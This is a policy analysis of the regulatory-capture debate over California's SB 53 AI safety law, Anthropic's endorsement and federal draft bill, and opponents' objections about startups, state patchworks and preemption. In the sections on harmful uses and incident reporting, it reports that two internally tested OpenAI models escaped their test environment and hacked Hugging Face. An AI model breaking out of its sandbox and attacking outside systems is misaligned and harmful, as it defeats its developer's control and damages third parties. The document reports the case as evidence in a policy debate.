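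Yandle has applied the theory to AI, though to a different company and a different kind of rule. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI systems, and Microsoft and Google also called for regulation. Yandle argued in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, written before SB 53, that OpenAI could profit by helping to set the standards that others would have to meet. He also worried that frequent meetings between regulators and companies would let rivals learn what the others were developing and compete less. He wrote that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?" His argument is strongest against licensing, which controls entry directly, and SB 53 doesn't require a licence.

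The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, extends the argument to AI safety rules in general. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and that people in the industry may share their fears, but it expects the resulting rules to burden small firms most. In its account, the leading developers have a motive to support such rules because competitors are close behind and prices are falling. They also know more about the technology than legislators do, so they can influence how a law defines the companies it covers, while entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market have no lobby.

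The objection about definitions does not fit SB 53 well, because the definition that Anthropic helped to shape favours smaller companies. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with revenue below $500 million and had proposed an early version of the exemption.

### The charge against Anthropic and its replies

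Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the states' new laws is hard to sustain. State legislatures considered more than 1,500 AI bills in a year, according to R Street, many more than one company could have prompted. SB 53 had its own sponsors, and Anthropic endorsed it late. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that the company had single-handedly caused states to legislate, though it reported that Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter.

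Anthropic still helped to pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei also counted the company among the "safety advocates", which in Yandle's terms makes it a Baptist as well as a possible bootlegger.

Clark responded to the concern about harm to startups by saying that simple rules with thresholds could benefit the whole industry. He called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and repeated Anthropic's point that Congress had not acted, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared disclosure to the labels on food, medicine and aircraft. Labels also have fixed costs, so the thresholds support his argument better than the comparison does.

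A week later, Amodei added in a statement that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers and that damaging them would make no sense. This argument holds for startups that build products on Claude, since they pay Anthropic and SB 53 places no requirements on them unless they train a frontier model of their own. But a startup that trains one is a rival, and Anthropic has no such reason to protect it.

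Amodei overstates SB 53's exemption in both of his defences of the bill. In 2025 he said it applied only to the very largest AI companies, and in August 2026 he said it "completely" exempted companies below a certain size. The law burdens smaller frontier developers less than Anthropic, as he argues, but it still applies to them.

Critics could strengthen their case with Anthropic's claim that leading developers already did much of what SB 53 required. If so, the bill cost Anthropic little, while a developer that published less would have to publish more. This is close to the standard Salop and Scheffman describe, which costs the dominant firm almost nothing. However, Anthropic's claim also covered its main rivals, so their costs would not rise much either. The bill would burden a large developer that had disclosed little, and Anthropic could charge more as a result only if that developer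 cut back or withdrew.

Anthropic might also have gained without raising anyone's costs. Senator Wiener praised it as a "courageous and steadfast champion" of safe innovation, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. A reputation for safety could help a company with customers, recruits and legislators, and endorsing a law that required little new was an easy way to earn one. Amodei evidently had his company's reputation in mind, since he told KQED that he did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" doing so. This explanation fits the facts of SB 53 better than raising rivals' costs does, but it is harder to test because it could explain almost any popular act by a company.

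### From disclosure to approval and pacing

By August 2026 the argument had shifted to stronger rules. In his June essay, Amodei described transparency laws as a way to gather evidence for later regulation and said the time had come to go further. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a computing threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the government be able to block the release of a dangerous model. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft.

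Sacks called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that it would create long queues for approval and handicap American companies against China, which he did not expect to adopt the same constraints. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) summarises the charge that Anthropic uses fear to win rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models.

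This version of the charge is much stronger than the one against SB 53. Requiring approval before release is a form of control over market entry. Delay costs companies more as the queue gets longer, and it hurts some more than others. A company that earns billions from its existing models can wait several months for permission to sell a new one, but a newcomer with a single unreleased model and no revenue may run out of money.

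Amodei answered in his August post that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. The testing it advocates is stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones. He also compared regulation to the courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect the vulnerable better than mob justice does. Stricter testing at the frontier does help companies that are catching up. But a company that catches up will face the full test just as it begins to threaten the leaders, so the strength of his answer depends on how quickly and fairly the testers work.

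Some critics think the leading companies want to restrain one another. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies and governments to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most capable models. The following month The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that this would let established companies spend less on training without fear of being overtaken by more ambitious competitors. It also objected to his request for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could discuss safety with one another, and said heavy regulation would strangle new companies.

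The magazine also compared disclosing safety practices to publishing railway rates. By its account, railway cartels lobbied for published rates because these exposed members that secretly gave customers discounts. Similarly, the disclosure under SB 53 that lets developers trust one another could also help them enforce an agreement not to compete.

The exemption for smaller companies doesn't answer the cartel charge, because a cartel can profit without raising its rivals' costs more than its own. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, found that a rule that raises everyone's costs can sometimes increase small firms' profits too, and they thought "collusive" might then describe it better than "predatory". But a cartel has to restrict something, such as output or research spending, and SB 53 restricts neither. The frameworks it requires describe how a company manages catastrophic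 risk, not what it charges or how much it spends on computing power, so they would be much weaker evidence of a cartel than a list of railway rates.

The charge fits pacing better, although one of its premises is doubtful for Anthropic. The magazine suggests that the companies want to slow down because they are losing money, but Kahn cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic had positive adjusted operating income in its latest completed quarter. Before the magazine's article appeared, Amodei argued that his preferred form of pacing would hurt the frontier companies' business because it would hold back only the very best models. Smaller companies could indeed catch up meanwhile. The leaders might still accept that in exchange for lower spending, particularly if the limits also bound any company that reached the frontier.

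### Benefit, sincerity and the merits of the rule

Accusations of regulatory capture often conflate the claims that a company benefits from a rule, that it is insincere about its reasons, and that the rule is bad. None of these claims implies another. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from a law that requires one in every home, but the alarms warn people of fires whether its managers care about safety or only about sales. A company can also sincerely support a rule that costs it money and helps nobody.

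Economists who took up Stigler's ideas have also treated who gains from a rule and whether it is worth having as separate questions. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman pointed out that rules that do more good than harm can still favour large firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is an expense that large drug companies can bear more easily than small innovators. The banking reforms that Congress passed in 2010 made banks safer, or at least aimed to, and drove many small ones out of business. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) warns against concluding from Stigler's work that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

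Kahn notes that big restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family businesses do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and he thinks the public is better off with the rules. The example supports AI regulation only loosely, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

Salop and Scheffman's theory does not settle whether a rule is bad. In 1983 they wrote that a strategy that raises costs and prices without raising demand surely reduces the total gains of buyers and sellers. By 1986 they had found exceptions, because sales may shift from an inefficient rival to a lower-cost producer. Their calculations concern the market for the product, so an assessment of a safety rule also has to count any harm it prevents to outsiders.

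Critics have interests too. Craft Ventures, which Sacks co-founded, invested in an AI startup that serves federal contractors, according to Gizmodo. That gives him a possible reason to dislike AI regulation, but it doesn't make his argument about queues wrong. A company's denials don't settle the matter either. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that Amodei himself said people "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over".

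A company's support for a rule is stronger evidence of sincerity when the rule would burden the company. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a company is sincere. If sincere and insincere companies would both endorse a profitable rule 90% of the time, an endorsement leaves the odds unchanged. But if the rule would be a heavy burden, and a sincere company would endorse it 50% of the time and an insincere one only 5% of the time, an endorsement raises the odds to ten to one in favour of sincerity. By Anthropic's own account, SB 53 placed little burden on it, so its endorsement is weak evidence of its motive. A company's position on a bill that would force it to change its practices is much stronger evidence.

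## The opponents' case: startups, overlapping state rules and a national standard

Opponents of SB 53 also had interests at stake, so their arguments need the same scrutiny as Anthropic's endorsement. Most said they shared the bill's aims but disagreed with its supporters about who should make the rules and who would bear the cost. Many asked for a federal law instead.

### What the opponents asked for

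In August 2025, while the Assembly was still considering SB 53, OpenAI took its case to Governor Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Chris Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked California to treat a developer as compliant once it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for AI developers, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He neither named the bill nor asked for a veto, which may be why accounts of OpenAI's position differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* reported that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI had lobbied against it. Lehane's proposal would have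 left the bill with little to require of OpenAI, because the company had announced a week earlier that it would sign the EU code and had already agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models for national-security risks.

The Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked for a veto of SB 53 and four other AI bills. It thought rules this broad belonged to the federal government, and it objected to the outside audits then in SB 53. In *Senate Bill 53* (2025), the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called the audits premature and the definition of a safety incident unworkable. Both letters date from August, before amendments removed the audits and narrowed the definition. On 11 September, the Assembly committee still listed both groups as opposed, along with Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, but it did not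 give Chamber of Progress's reasons.

Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said state laws in general would burden AI companies too much, and they pushed for federal legislation to block those laws, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025).

After Newsom signed the bill, some of these companies softened. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reported that Meta called the law "a positive step" and that OpenAI was pleased it created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed, and its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said SB 53 put startups at a disadvantage, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency bills*.

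OpenAI went furthest. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised the California, New York and Illinois laws as the start of a de facto national standard and listed independent audits among its essential elements. A month later the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training.

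### One rule or fifty

In Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz said a small company has to work out how to obey a California law that might conflict with one in Texas and differ from another in Florida. The legal work grows with each state, and the public may be no safer for it. Even if legislatures start with the same text, their laws can still diverge. The Consumer Technology Association's David Grossman called SB 53 a "slippery slope" for this reason.

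So far the frontier laws overlap more than they conflict. If a developer discovers a reportable incident on 1 March, California requires a report by 16 March, and New York and Illinois require one by 4 March. The developer can satisfy all three states by reporting to each by 4 March, provided they keep the same definition of an incident. The opponents' letters on SB 53 contain no example of two state duties that a developer could not both obey.

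The developer does lose the extra 12 days that California allows. When state laws differ only in strictness, a company operating nationally follows the strictest. Opponents are then objecting that one state sets policy for the whole country, rather than that state duties conflict. Illinois has already set national policy in this way with its audit requirement.

Opponents also make a constitutional argument against state AI laws. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts infer that a state may not burden that commerce excessively, even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) gives a strict version of the underlying principle, that no state may project its laws into another, even if it is convinced that everyone would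 benefit.

The Supreme Court has been more permissive. In 2023 it upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs bred in confined stalls, although the law affected farms in other states. *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a memo from the startup lobby American Innovators Network, acknowledges the Court's observation that such effects are not unusual in an interconnected national market.

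In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that state rules affect AI developers differently from pork farmers. Farmers could change all their barns, set some aside for California or stop selling there. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot keep the model out of one state. It also has no price to raise if the model is free, and it cannot write a safety assessment for California alone.

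That is a good argument against some laws, but Perault and Ramaswamy did not aim it at SB 53. Their examples were Colorado's AI law, a California bill on discriminatory automated decisions, and New York's RAISE Act before its amendment. They worried most that New York might stop a developer in Washington State from releasing an open model. SB 53 does not block releases, and New York has since dropped that provision. The pork law also made farmers change how they raised animals, whereas a developer can satisfy SB 53's main duty by accurately describing what it already does.

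Ramaswamy and Perault concede in *The Evidence Gap* (2026) that judges almost never have the data to weigh a state AI law's costs against its benefits. That also makes it hard to show that the costs are clearly excessive.

Their free speech argument fits SB 53 better. They note that federal appeals judges found that comparable laws requiring disclosures from social media companies burdened free speech. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information, so a challenge on this ground would not depend on what the law costs.

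The political objection does not depend on how the courts rule. People in Texas cannot vote out California's legislators, and Anthropic asked California to act because Congress had not. But many of the companies with the heaviest duties are based in California, and Congress can override the state's law whenever it agrees on a replacement.

### Startups, small developers and harmful uses

When it published its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) wrote, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." It warned of a repeat of California's 1970 environmental law, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build. Perault and Ramaswamy add that a startup may have no general counsel or policy staff, so compliance takes time from the people building the product. Having to assess catastrophic risks may also draw a small team away from fixing ordinary safety faults that affect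 more people.

These costs are real, but SB 53 puts few of them on startups, since most never train a frontier model and those that do have lighter duties while their revenue is small. OpenAI had asked California to exempt smaller developers, and the final bill came close to doing so. Lehane also warned that Chinese companies would ignore state laws and gain from the burden on their American rivals. Their gain would depend on the size of that burden, and SB 53 does not slow anyone's training.

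Other opponents complained that the bill was too lenient on small companies. In a joint letter reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that a law about catastrophic risk should depend on how dangerous a model is, not on its developer's revenue. They cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer with influential models, and quoted the governor's working group, which had advised against thresholds based on company size.

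This is the opponents' best-supported criticism of the bill's design. It also contradicts their argument about startups, because addressing it would mean putting heavier duties on small developers with powerful models. The joint letter contained a more modest request that would help both sides, which was for the legislature to make clear that a developer is not responsible for a model after an unaffiliated company has substantially modified it.

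McCune and the Business Software Alliance would regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves. The alliance pointed out that the same model can suggest recipes or help run critical infrastructure, which carry very different risks. Perault and Ramaswamy think general laws against fraud or discrimination also stay useful longer than rules written for one technology.

Regulating uses of AI is sensible for most harms, but it leaves a gap that became clear in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not released the models, so no customer had misused them, and a law about uses would have had nobody to regulate except the developer.

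### Duplicate promises, trade secrets and attackers

OpenAI's complaint about duplication had some merit. If a company already documents its risks for European regulators, a second document with the same content makes nobody safer. The legislature granted half of the request. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as equivalent if they are at least as strict and address catastrophic risk, but it cannot do the same for the EU code.

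Lehane wanted more than this, since a developer would have qualified by signing a code or an agreement. A federal agency's testing may be more expert than California's could be, as he argued, because the agency can draw on classified information. But that testing informs the government, and the public might learn nothing from it.

The strongest objection to publication is that it might help attackers. The Business Software Alliance warned that detailed safety protocols could become a "roadmap for bad actors". An attacker who knew which tests a model must pass, and which safeguards apply if it fails, could use that information to look for weaknesses. The alliance was criticising an earlier draft that required more detail, whereas the final law allows redactions and keeps the summaries of risks from internal use confidential.

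The joint letter objected to those summaries too. It warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from the state, and argued that the law should exempt sensitive information outright instead of making companies justify each redaction. SB 53 exempts the summaries from public records requests and tells the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to staff who need them. Those protections do little against a hacker, so the seriousness of the risk depends on how specific the summaries are and how well the office secures its computers. With an outright exemption, however, outsiders could no longer tell where a company had left something out.

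The opponents had a similar worry about incident reporting. The alliance said the August draft would have required a company to report a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access to a model's weights, and predicted too many reports with little gain in safety. The legislature agreed to narrow the definition of an incident, and under the final text a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

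The law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, but OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The August draft might have required a report because it also covered loss of control that damaged property. The opponents were right about the clerical error, but within a year the narrower definition had left out a serious case.

### The opponents' interests

A developer that has never published a safety framework benefits if no law passes, because it avoids the work of writing a framework, keeps its practices from critics and rivals, and avoids penalties for departing from its own rules. Developers that release open weights have a further reason to object. Anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it, so an honest developer would have to admit in its framework how little control it has after release. Meta has released many of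 its models this way, so its mild praise for SB 53 is somewhat surprising, though it gave up nothing by praising a law that had already been signed.

OpenAI's 2025 proposal would also have favoured OpenAI over Meta, which refused to sign the EU code and so could not have used that route to compliance. Andreessen Horowitz makes money when its startups grow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, helped write the letter that asked for small developers to be covered. If Anthropic's support for SB 53 is suspicious because the law burdens others, that request is more suspicious, since it would have raised costs for companies much smaller than the association's largest members.

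The legal duty that OpenAI requested in August 2026 would impose costs on its competitors similar to those it already bears. The company said that its new safeguards for training had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a duty could create a regulatory "moat" around established firms, but that the protections might still be needed. The recent behavior of OpenAI's own models supports that second point, and it is stronger evidence for the rule than the company's motives are against it.

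Separating motive from argument also helps the opponents. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a malicious developer could comply with procedural rules and still release something harmful. That is true of SB 53, which sets no safety standard, whatever their firm invests in. But it is as much a reason to strengthen the law as to reject it. The objections about company size and the security of state records are likewise reasons to amend the law. Only the objection that a state should not make such rules at all would require California to do nothing.

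### Attempts to displace state law without a replacement

Nearly everyone in the debate, including Anthropic, said that a national standard would be better than separate state laws. They disagreed about what should happen until Congress wrote one. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, without a detailed federal standard to replace them. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. The Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

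Support for such a freeze is better evidence of a company's motives than a letter about a patchwork of state laws. A company that mainly wanted a single rule could ask the states to copy one another until Congress acted, as OpenAI did in 2026, while one that mainly wanted no rule would prefer the freeze. OpenAI, Meta and Google supported a moratorium in 2025. They may have believed that it would push Congress to legislate, or that state laws would be hard to remove later, but it would also have spared them any binding duty in the meantime.

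After the Senate vote, the administration tried to restrain the states without Congress. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband grant programme. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

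A president cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made this objection within days of the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order relies on lawsuits and money, which can work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the original.

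The administration also intervened against Utah's HB 286, a bill much like California's SB 53. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, proposed the bill, which used SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, as in California. Unlike SB 53, it would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots.

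On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fear of conflicting state duties doesn't explain the White House's opposition well. A developer already complying with SB 53 could have reused most of its documents in Utah, and the legislature could have removed the child protection plans if they were the problem. In June Fiefia won the primary for a state Senate seat, beating the sitting Republican senator by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

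## The case that companies back weak rules to keep out stronger ones

A company can gain from a mild law that burdens every developer equally, if passing it keeps legislators from passing a stricter one. A strategy of raising rivals' costs, by contrast, works only if the law burdens competitors more. If preventing a stricter law is the motive, rivals should welcome the mild law too, and the clauses that determine how easily anyone can strengthen it later are the place to look for evidence.

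### How a mild rule can forestall a strict one

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out the theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), using pollution as their case. In their model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay to organise and lobby for a compulsory standard. If firms have already cut enough, the further cut that lobbying could win is worth less to consumers than the lobbying would cost, so they don't lobby.

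Suppose advocates value each point of strictness at 10, complying costs firms 8 a point, and a campaign would cost the advocates 30 and win a rule of strictness 6. If firms do nothing, the campaign gains the advocates 60, so they run it, and firms pay 48. If firms voluntarily adopt strictness 2, a campaign would still gain the advocates another 40, so they would still run it. If firms adopt strictness 3, a campaign would gain only 30, which equals its cost, so the advocates have no reason to start one. Firms then pay 24 instead of 48, and the advocates end up with a net gain of 30 either way.

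Maxwell and his colleagues found conditions under which self-regulation leaves both sides better off, once the cost of lobbying is counted. They also found that firms cut toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, which they took to mean that the threat of regulation was greater there. The gain to both sides depends on the people who would pay for the lobbying campaign being the ones who would benefit. If a few advocates pay and millions of other people benefit, those millions get a rule of strictness 3 when they could have had 6.

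A mild statute can deter advocates in place of the voluntary effort, and preemption makes it much more effective. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It can set a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows them. Under a ceiling, advocates have to win in Congress rather than in whichever state is most receptive. If that raises the cost of their campaign from 30 to 50, a statute of strictness 1 is enough to deter them. Firms then pay 8, and the advocates are left with 10 instead of 30. Stopping the ceiling would be worth up to 20 to the advocates, which helps explain why safety groups that like disclosure laws fight so hard over preemption.

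SB 53 does not stop other states from passing stricter laws. Illinois copied most of it and added independent audits a little over nine months after Newsom signed it. A mild law can make the next campaign easier, since it gives legislators elsewhere definitions to copy and a record to cite. The theory that companies back weak rules to keep out stronger ones therefore applies better to a federal law that bars stricter state laws than to SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025.

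### Disclosure and business as usual

Critics made this argument before SB 53 had its disclosure duties. In June 2025 Amodei opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in the New York Times and suggested a federal transparency standard. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, replied that a federal law that required basic disclosure and stopped states from going further could be as harmful as no law. The three, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, agreed with Amodei that developers should have to disclose more. They objected to a law that required only disclosure, because they also wanted bans on the worst uses, testing before release, limits on the use of personal data and stronger antitrust enforcement.

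A company can comply with a disclosure law by publishing a lax safety framework. The company can then point to its compliance, and legislators can point to the law, even though the company has not changed its products or methods. Brennan and colleagues cited facial recognition as a precedent. When campaigners called for bans on police use of the technology in 2019, several companies switched from resisting regulation to supporting it. Washington State then passed a law, supported by Microsoft, that provided for optional audits and consultation instead of a ban.

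The precedent shows that a company backed less than campaigners wanted, but not that a ban would otherwise have passed. The same doubt applies to the frontier laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This could be because companies used mild bills to crowd out strict ones, or because mild bills were easier to pass.

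### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic's proposals for federal law are better evidence, because they include the terms on which it would accept preemption. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published in June 2026, sets out in detail the proposals in Amodei's essay of that month. The framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research and development. The budget test would cover well-funded laboratories with little revenue, which SB 53 leaves in its lighter tier.

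On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) compared the draft unfavourably with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced in July. The Act contains the rules on catastrophic risk from a 269-page discussion draft that the two published in June and then split up.

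| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Required; licensing, ratings and random assignment suggested | Commerce Department licenses those who assess the largest developers | Register with Commerce, with no licence or standards | Illinois requires a yearly audit from 2028 |
| Blocking a model | Several options, including court action | Commerce can suspend first, with court review later | Commerce must persuade a federal judge | No specific power; state courts keep their general ones |
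| Rulemaking | Agency reviews coverage yearly and may do more | Commerce sets and updates minimum requirements | Almost none | California's technology department can only recommend new definitions |
| Stricter state law | Barred only in return for a federal law as strong as the framework | Barred on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Barred on the same subjects, and on suspending models | Any state may go further |

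Anthropic's June framework warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that an agency rate evaluators and randomly assign good ones in high-stakes cases, that a pooled industry fund pay them, and that governments explore licensing. The October draft leaves out licensing. Evaluators would certify themselves, and a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. An evaluator on a fixed fee can still expect to lose next year's contract if it is harsh.

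To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator must show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It can lose the licence if models it passed turn out to be unsafe, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Developers would still choose among the licensed evaluators, and the bill shields those evaluators from nearly all lawsuits, so holding them accountable depends heavily on the department being willing to revoke licences. The licensing rules apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Somewhat smaller developers need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks.

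Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after making a preliminary determination that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, but the Secretary can replace it with a renewable 90-day final order. Before a final order, courts can intervene only on constitutional grounds. Disobeying an order costs up to $10 million a day.

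Anthropic's draft reverses the sequence by requiring the Commerce Department to petition a federal court in Washington, D.C., first. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

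Those numbers come from California's SB 53, which uses them to determine which risks a company must write about, so a high threshold means a shorter document. Under the draft, they determine when the government may act, so a high threshold lets a dangerous model keep running. Mother Jones pointed out that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall short of the threshold. But it went too far in concluding that the government could not regulate such a model at all, since liability and other law would still apply.

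The June framework listed court action as one way to prevent abuse, and the draft is consistent with that. But the framework would also have let an agency seek a ban on new releases when a developer had skipped its evaluation or hired an unqualified evaluator. The draft does not make these failures grounds for blocking a model, though they are much easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe.

The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Under Anthropic's draft, as Hashim describes it, the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules, even though Anthropic expects AI to advance very quickly. The June framework had said that rulemaking could help keep guidance current if the law limited the agency's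 discretion.

The FRONTIER Act lets the department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine who is covered, but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the rules won't cover those models until Congress acts.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws. The bill doesn't define "new", but Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The limit on states in the June discussion draft would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, but Section 9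 has no expiry date.

The bill would also shield more developers from state law than it would regulate. Its duties begin at 10^26 operations, but section 9 protects anyone who builds an AI model. A state could not make a small developer disclose the catastrophic risks of a dangerous model, even though the bill would require nothing of that developer.

Anthropic's draft covers much the same subjects and would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Eight states are already seeking this kind of suspension by suing OpenAI to stop further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, according to the newsletter thezvi.

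### The objections and Anthropic's reply

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, was the mildest of the prominent critics. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and thought Anthropic deserved some credit, because no other frontier developer had proposed as much. He preferred it to the FRONTIER Act on evaluators' access to information and on keeping them in place continuously. But he judged it weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, and thought a bill written after the summer's incidents should have gone further than one from July. He expected that, without licensing, evaluators would compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

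Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, thought the draft would leave people less protected, because it would take away a power that state courts already have and give the federal government one that it could rarely use. He also objected that the draft requires the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of not blocking it. A judge would hear about that harm anyway, because Commerce would have to prove it. Calvin's argument about state courts is more serious, because under the draft, if a federal petition failed, nobody else could stop the model on those grounds.

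Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly, argued that by Anthropic's own standard the draft should not have preempted any state law. Anthropic's June framework said that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Bores said the draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than state law on internal use, reporting deadlines and the kinds of risk covered. The draft's lack of protections against evaluator shopping supports his argument, although the framework had only suggested those protections.

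Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions in his newsletter, thezvi, came closest to alleging the strategy that Maxwell and his colleagues modelled. He accused Anthropic of trying to use the last weeks of a Republican Congress to override important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. He admitted that he had not yet read the bill, so he relied on the others for his view of its text, but not for his point that Anthropic was offering a weaker compromise than July's when public alarm had made a stronger bill more likely.

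Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that thezvi reproduced. He wrote that congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said preemption should be narrow, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not constrain other regulation. On blocking, he wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but thought so large a power needed a guard against abuse. He accepted that the bar for using it could not be so high that nobody ever did.

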